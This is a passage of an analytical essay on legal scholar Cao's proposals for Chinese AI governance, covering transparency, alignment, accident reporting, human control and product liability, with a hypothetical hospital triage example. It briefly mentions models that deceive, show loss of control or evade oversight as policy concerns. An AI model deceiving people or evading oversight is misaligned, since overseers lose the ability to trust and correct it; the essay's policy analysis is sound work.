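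### Transparency and explanation

Cao wants people to know when they are dealing with an AI system and, where necessary, to get an explanation of its decision. The greater the effect on someone's life, the fuller the explanation should be. He explicitly says that companies need not publish source code or trade secrets.

The hospital would therefore tell the patient that software had ranked her and that her score was low because she had normal blood pressure and no chest pain. Her doctor could object that heart attacks in women often cause other symptoms. The source code would help them less, since a trained system's behaviour depends largely on numbers it learned from data.

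Somebody has to compare many patients to discover that the system did worse with women in general, because an explanation of one score would not reveal it. Cao hopes transparency will give researchers first-hand data on risks, but he does not say which results companies should release. His German Law Journal article is more specific about general-purpose models, recommending that developers publish the rules they train the models to follow, as OpenAI and Anthropic do.

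### Value alignment in training

Cao argues that designers build values into an algorithm's objective, the quantity it is trained to improve, though algorithms are not good or evil by nature. A system trained only to maximize clicks may spread vulgar content or amplify prejudice. He wants alignment requirements for data cleaning, training and safety testing.

Simple accuracy would be a bad objective for the hospital's system, because if 2% of patients had a life-threatening condition, a system that called every patient non-urgent would be right 98% of the time. The developer could first use later diagnoses to correct the old records. In training, it could count a missed heart attack as 50 times worse than an unnecessary early examination. It could then test the system on 500 men and 500 women known to have had heart attacks. If the system missed 20 of the men (4%) and 70 of the women (14%),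 the developer would find the fault before the system was used on patients.

Cao goes further and says that alignment can "weld" honesty, fairness and avoiding harm into a model, so that it can tell right from wrong. This is too confident, and his longer article is more careful. Its abstract, in the notice from Shenzhen University Law School, lists badly specified rewards and deception by models among the unsolved engineering problems. The article discusses training on human ratings, which is expensive and can pass on the raters' prejudices. It also covers Anthropic's method of having a second model check answers against written principles, which leaves open who should choose the principles.

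The choice of values matters even in the hospital, because giving women with unusual symptoms higher scores would save some of them but make other patients wait longer. Cao suggests a core of widely shared values, with local choice or democratic control over disputed ones. He also mentions a technical standard for value alignment that Shenzhen is developing, which he describes as China's first.

### Accident reports and company governance

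China's revised Cybersecurity Law took effect in January 2026, according to the law firm Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026) ("AI monthly"). Cao calls the law's new article on AI, which requires risk monitoring and assessment, an important step. He proposes adding a system for reporting major AI accidents, graded by severity and modelled on the systems for workplace and drug safety. A provider would have to report and respond when its system caused major damage or showed signs of serious loss of control.

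Chinese workplace rules grade accidents by deaths, serious injuries and financial loss, and the grade determines how high up the report goes. In drug safety, by contrast, manufacturers and health workers keep reporting suspected side effects after a medicine goes on sale, because trials are too small to reveal rare ones.

The drug model suits the imagined case better. One hospital might blame a missed heart attack on bad luck. If 40 hospitals each reported two, the authorities would have 80 cases and could notice that 60 of the patients were women. Under a rule that covered only accidents with several deaths, they would miss the pattern, because the harm is spread across many places. Cao recognises that small faults can accumulate, but he does not define a major accident or say who would receive the reports.

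Because algorithms change within days and regulators cannot keep up, he also expects companies to set up ethics committees, name someone responsible for safety, carry out internal audits and manage risks throughout a system's life. The hospital's supplier might then have questioned its training records early on, but it would have been checking itself, as companies do under the Seoul commitments.

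### Human control

Cao wants to reserve the gravest decisions for people and give them a real opportunity to review and reject an algorithm's advice. He expects this to become harder as AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, grow more independent.

Shenzhen's courts already work under a similar rule. The Supreme People's Court forbids AI from replacing judges however far the technology advances, according to Southern Metropolis Daily's *从辅助办案到数智原生* (2026) ("From case assistance to digital-native courts"). The Shenzhen courts launched their system in June 2024. It organises files, suggests the points in dispute and drafts judgments. The judge must first decide the facts, the law and the outcome, and the system records those decisions.

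Human review risks becoming a formality. Chen Bing and Xu Qidi (2026), in *人工智能司法应用须守住人本底线* ("Judicial uses of AI must respect a human bottom line"), warn of automation bias, in which a judge may check a sentence suggested by AI less carefully because it looks technically authoritative. Even the order in which software lists similar cases can influence a judge. They would keep human review but require that the reviewer be able to understand the basis for the output, check the important facts and rules, and reject the suggestion.

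That answer is right in principle, but following it takes time. Shenzhen judges closed an average of 744 cases each in 2025, about three per working day and 249 more than the year before. Appeals and reversals fell sharply, which is some evidence against careless review, although the white paper that reports these figures also credits other reforms.

Cao asks for "meaningful" human involvement without saying how to measure it. The hospital could occasionally show nurses deliberately wrong scores in training exercises and count how often they corrected them. If they caught only three of 50 errors, their approval would offer patients little protection.

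### Product liability

Cao treats AI systems as products and says the law should never regard them as persons. By contrast, the Fudan report describes superintelligence as a new kind of agent with which people could make ethical contracts. Under Cao's scheme, the developer or provider pays when a defect causes harm. The injured person must prove the defect and the causal link, but not that anyone was careless. He expects companies to spend more on safety once unsafe products cost them money.

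The patient's lawyers could use the gap between 4% and 14% as evidence of a defect. They would also need a medical expert to show that earlier treatment would have reduced the damage, but they would not have to find the engineer who chose the records. The developer would probably blame the nurse for accepting the score. Cao values human review partly because it leaves someone to hold accountable, but he does not explain how to stop that person from taking the blame for a company's defective product.

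Cao says that existing law needs new definitions of product, producer, defect, compensable damage and causation. "Defect" is a particular problem. American law came to treat a malfunction as a departure from the maker's design, and *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI* argues that this fits physical goods better than AI. The hospital's system learned from the developer's records, as it was designed to.

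Hong Wu rejects the expansion of product liability. In *Fault-Based Liability for Artificial Intelligence Torts*, Wu argues that a high-risk activity does not by itself justify liability without fault, and that courts should assess how each party behaved. In the hospital example, a judge could then compare the conduct of the developer, the managers and the nurse.

Wu's point about high risk does not fully address Cao's proposal, in which the company pays because its product was defective. On fault, the best reply is that a patient can test what a product does more easily than she can reconstruct decisions inside a company. Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, considers product liability one of the most promising approaches because it focuses on defects in the product itself.

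Even so, most patients may be unable to prove a defect. *人工智能致损对传统《侵权责任法》的挑战及立法回应* (2020), a Chinese article on AI and tort law, proposes that companies should have to disprove design defects. *人工智能产品责任的立法更新* (2024), on updating AI product liability, would let courts presume causation in some cases. Cao's German Law Journal article would similarly require a provider to prove that a harmful decision rested on permitted factors. His *Qunzhong* essay leaves out any such shift in the burden of proof, although it would help the patient more than anything else in his liability scheme.

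### Before and after Tencent

Cao's views have not clearly changed since he moved to Shenzhen University in 2026. He had already written about liability for AI accidents under a Tencent byline. The German Law Journal article originated in his Tencent years but also discusses events of January 2026, so it is hard to assign to either job.

The essay takes a firmer position on accidents than the article does. The article proposes that companies share near-misses in a confidential forum, while the essay proposes a duty to report major accidents. But the essay drops Cao's proposed AI commission and the burden of proof on providers. Its short length and official audience could explain these omissions as easily as a change of mind. Cao ends the essay by hoping for AI that reassures people and extends their abilities (让人放心、把人放大), a slogan that the Fudan report credits to Tencent Research Institute.

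### Comparison with the summit texts

The matches in this table are an outside analysis and not Cao's own.

| Cao's safeguard | Nearest counterpart at the summits | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Calls at Bletchley and Seoul for developers to be more open | Cao also wants explanations for individuals |
| Value alignment | Concern at Bletchley about models that do not behave as intended | Governments set no requirements for training |
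| Monitoring and accident reports | Risk assessment and internal accountability in the Seoul company commitments | Cao wants a duty to report major accidents |
| Human control | Concern at Seoul about models that evade oversight | Cao also covers ordinary decisions by doctors and judges |
| Product liability | None | Cao wants injured people to be able to claim compensation |

The absence of liability is unsurprising, because a political declaration cannot give a patient the right to sue. The Seoul commitments would probably not cover the hospital's system either, since it is a specialised tool rather than a frontier model. Cao's programme offers people harmed by ordinary algorithms more than anything governments or companies agreed at the summits.

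Cao's safeguards offer less protection against the most severe risks. The essay has no equivalent of the Seoul promise to stop developing a model whose risks cannot be kept below a threshold. Accident reporting works well when errors are frequent and limited, as in hospitals. If a model helped someone release a dangerous pathogen, the first report could come too late, unless the developer had already reported warning signs.
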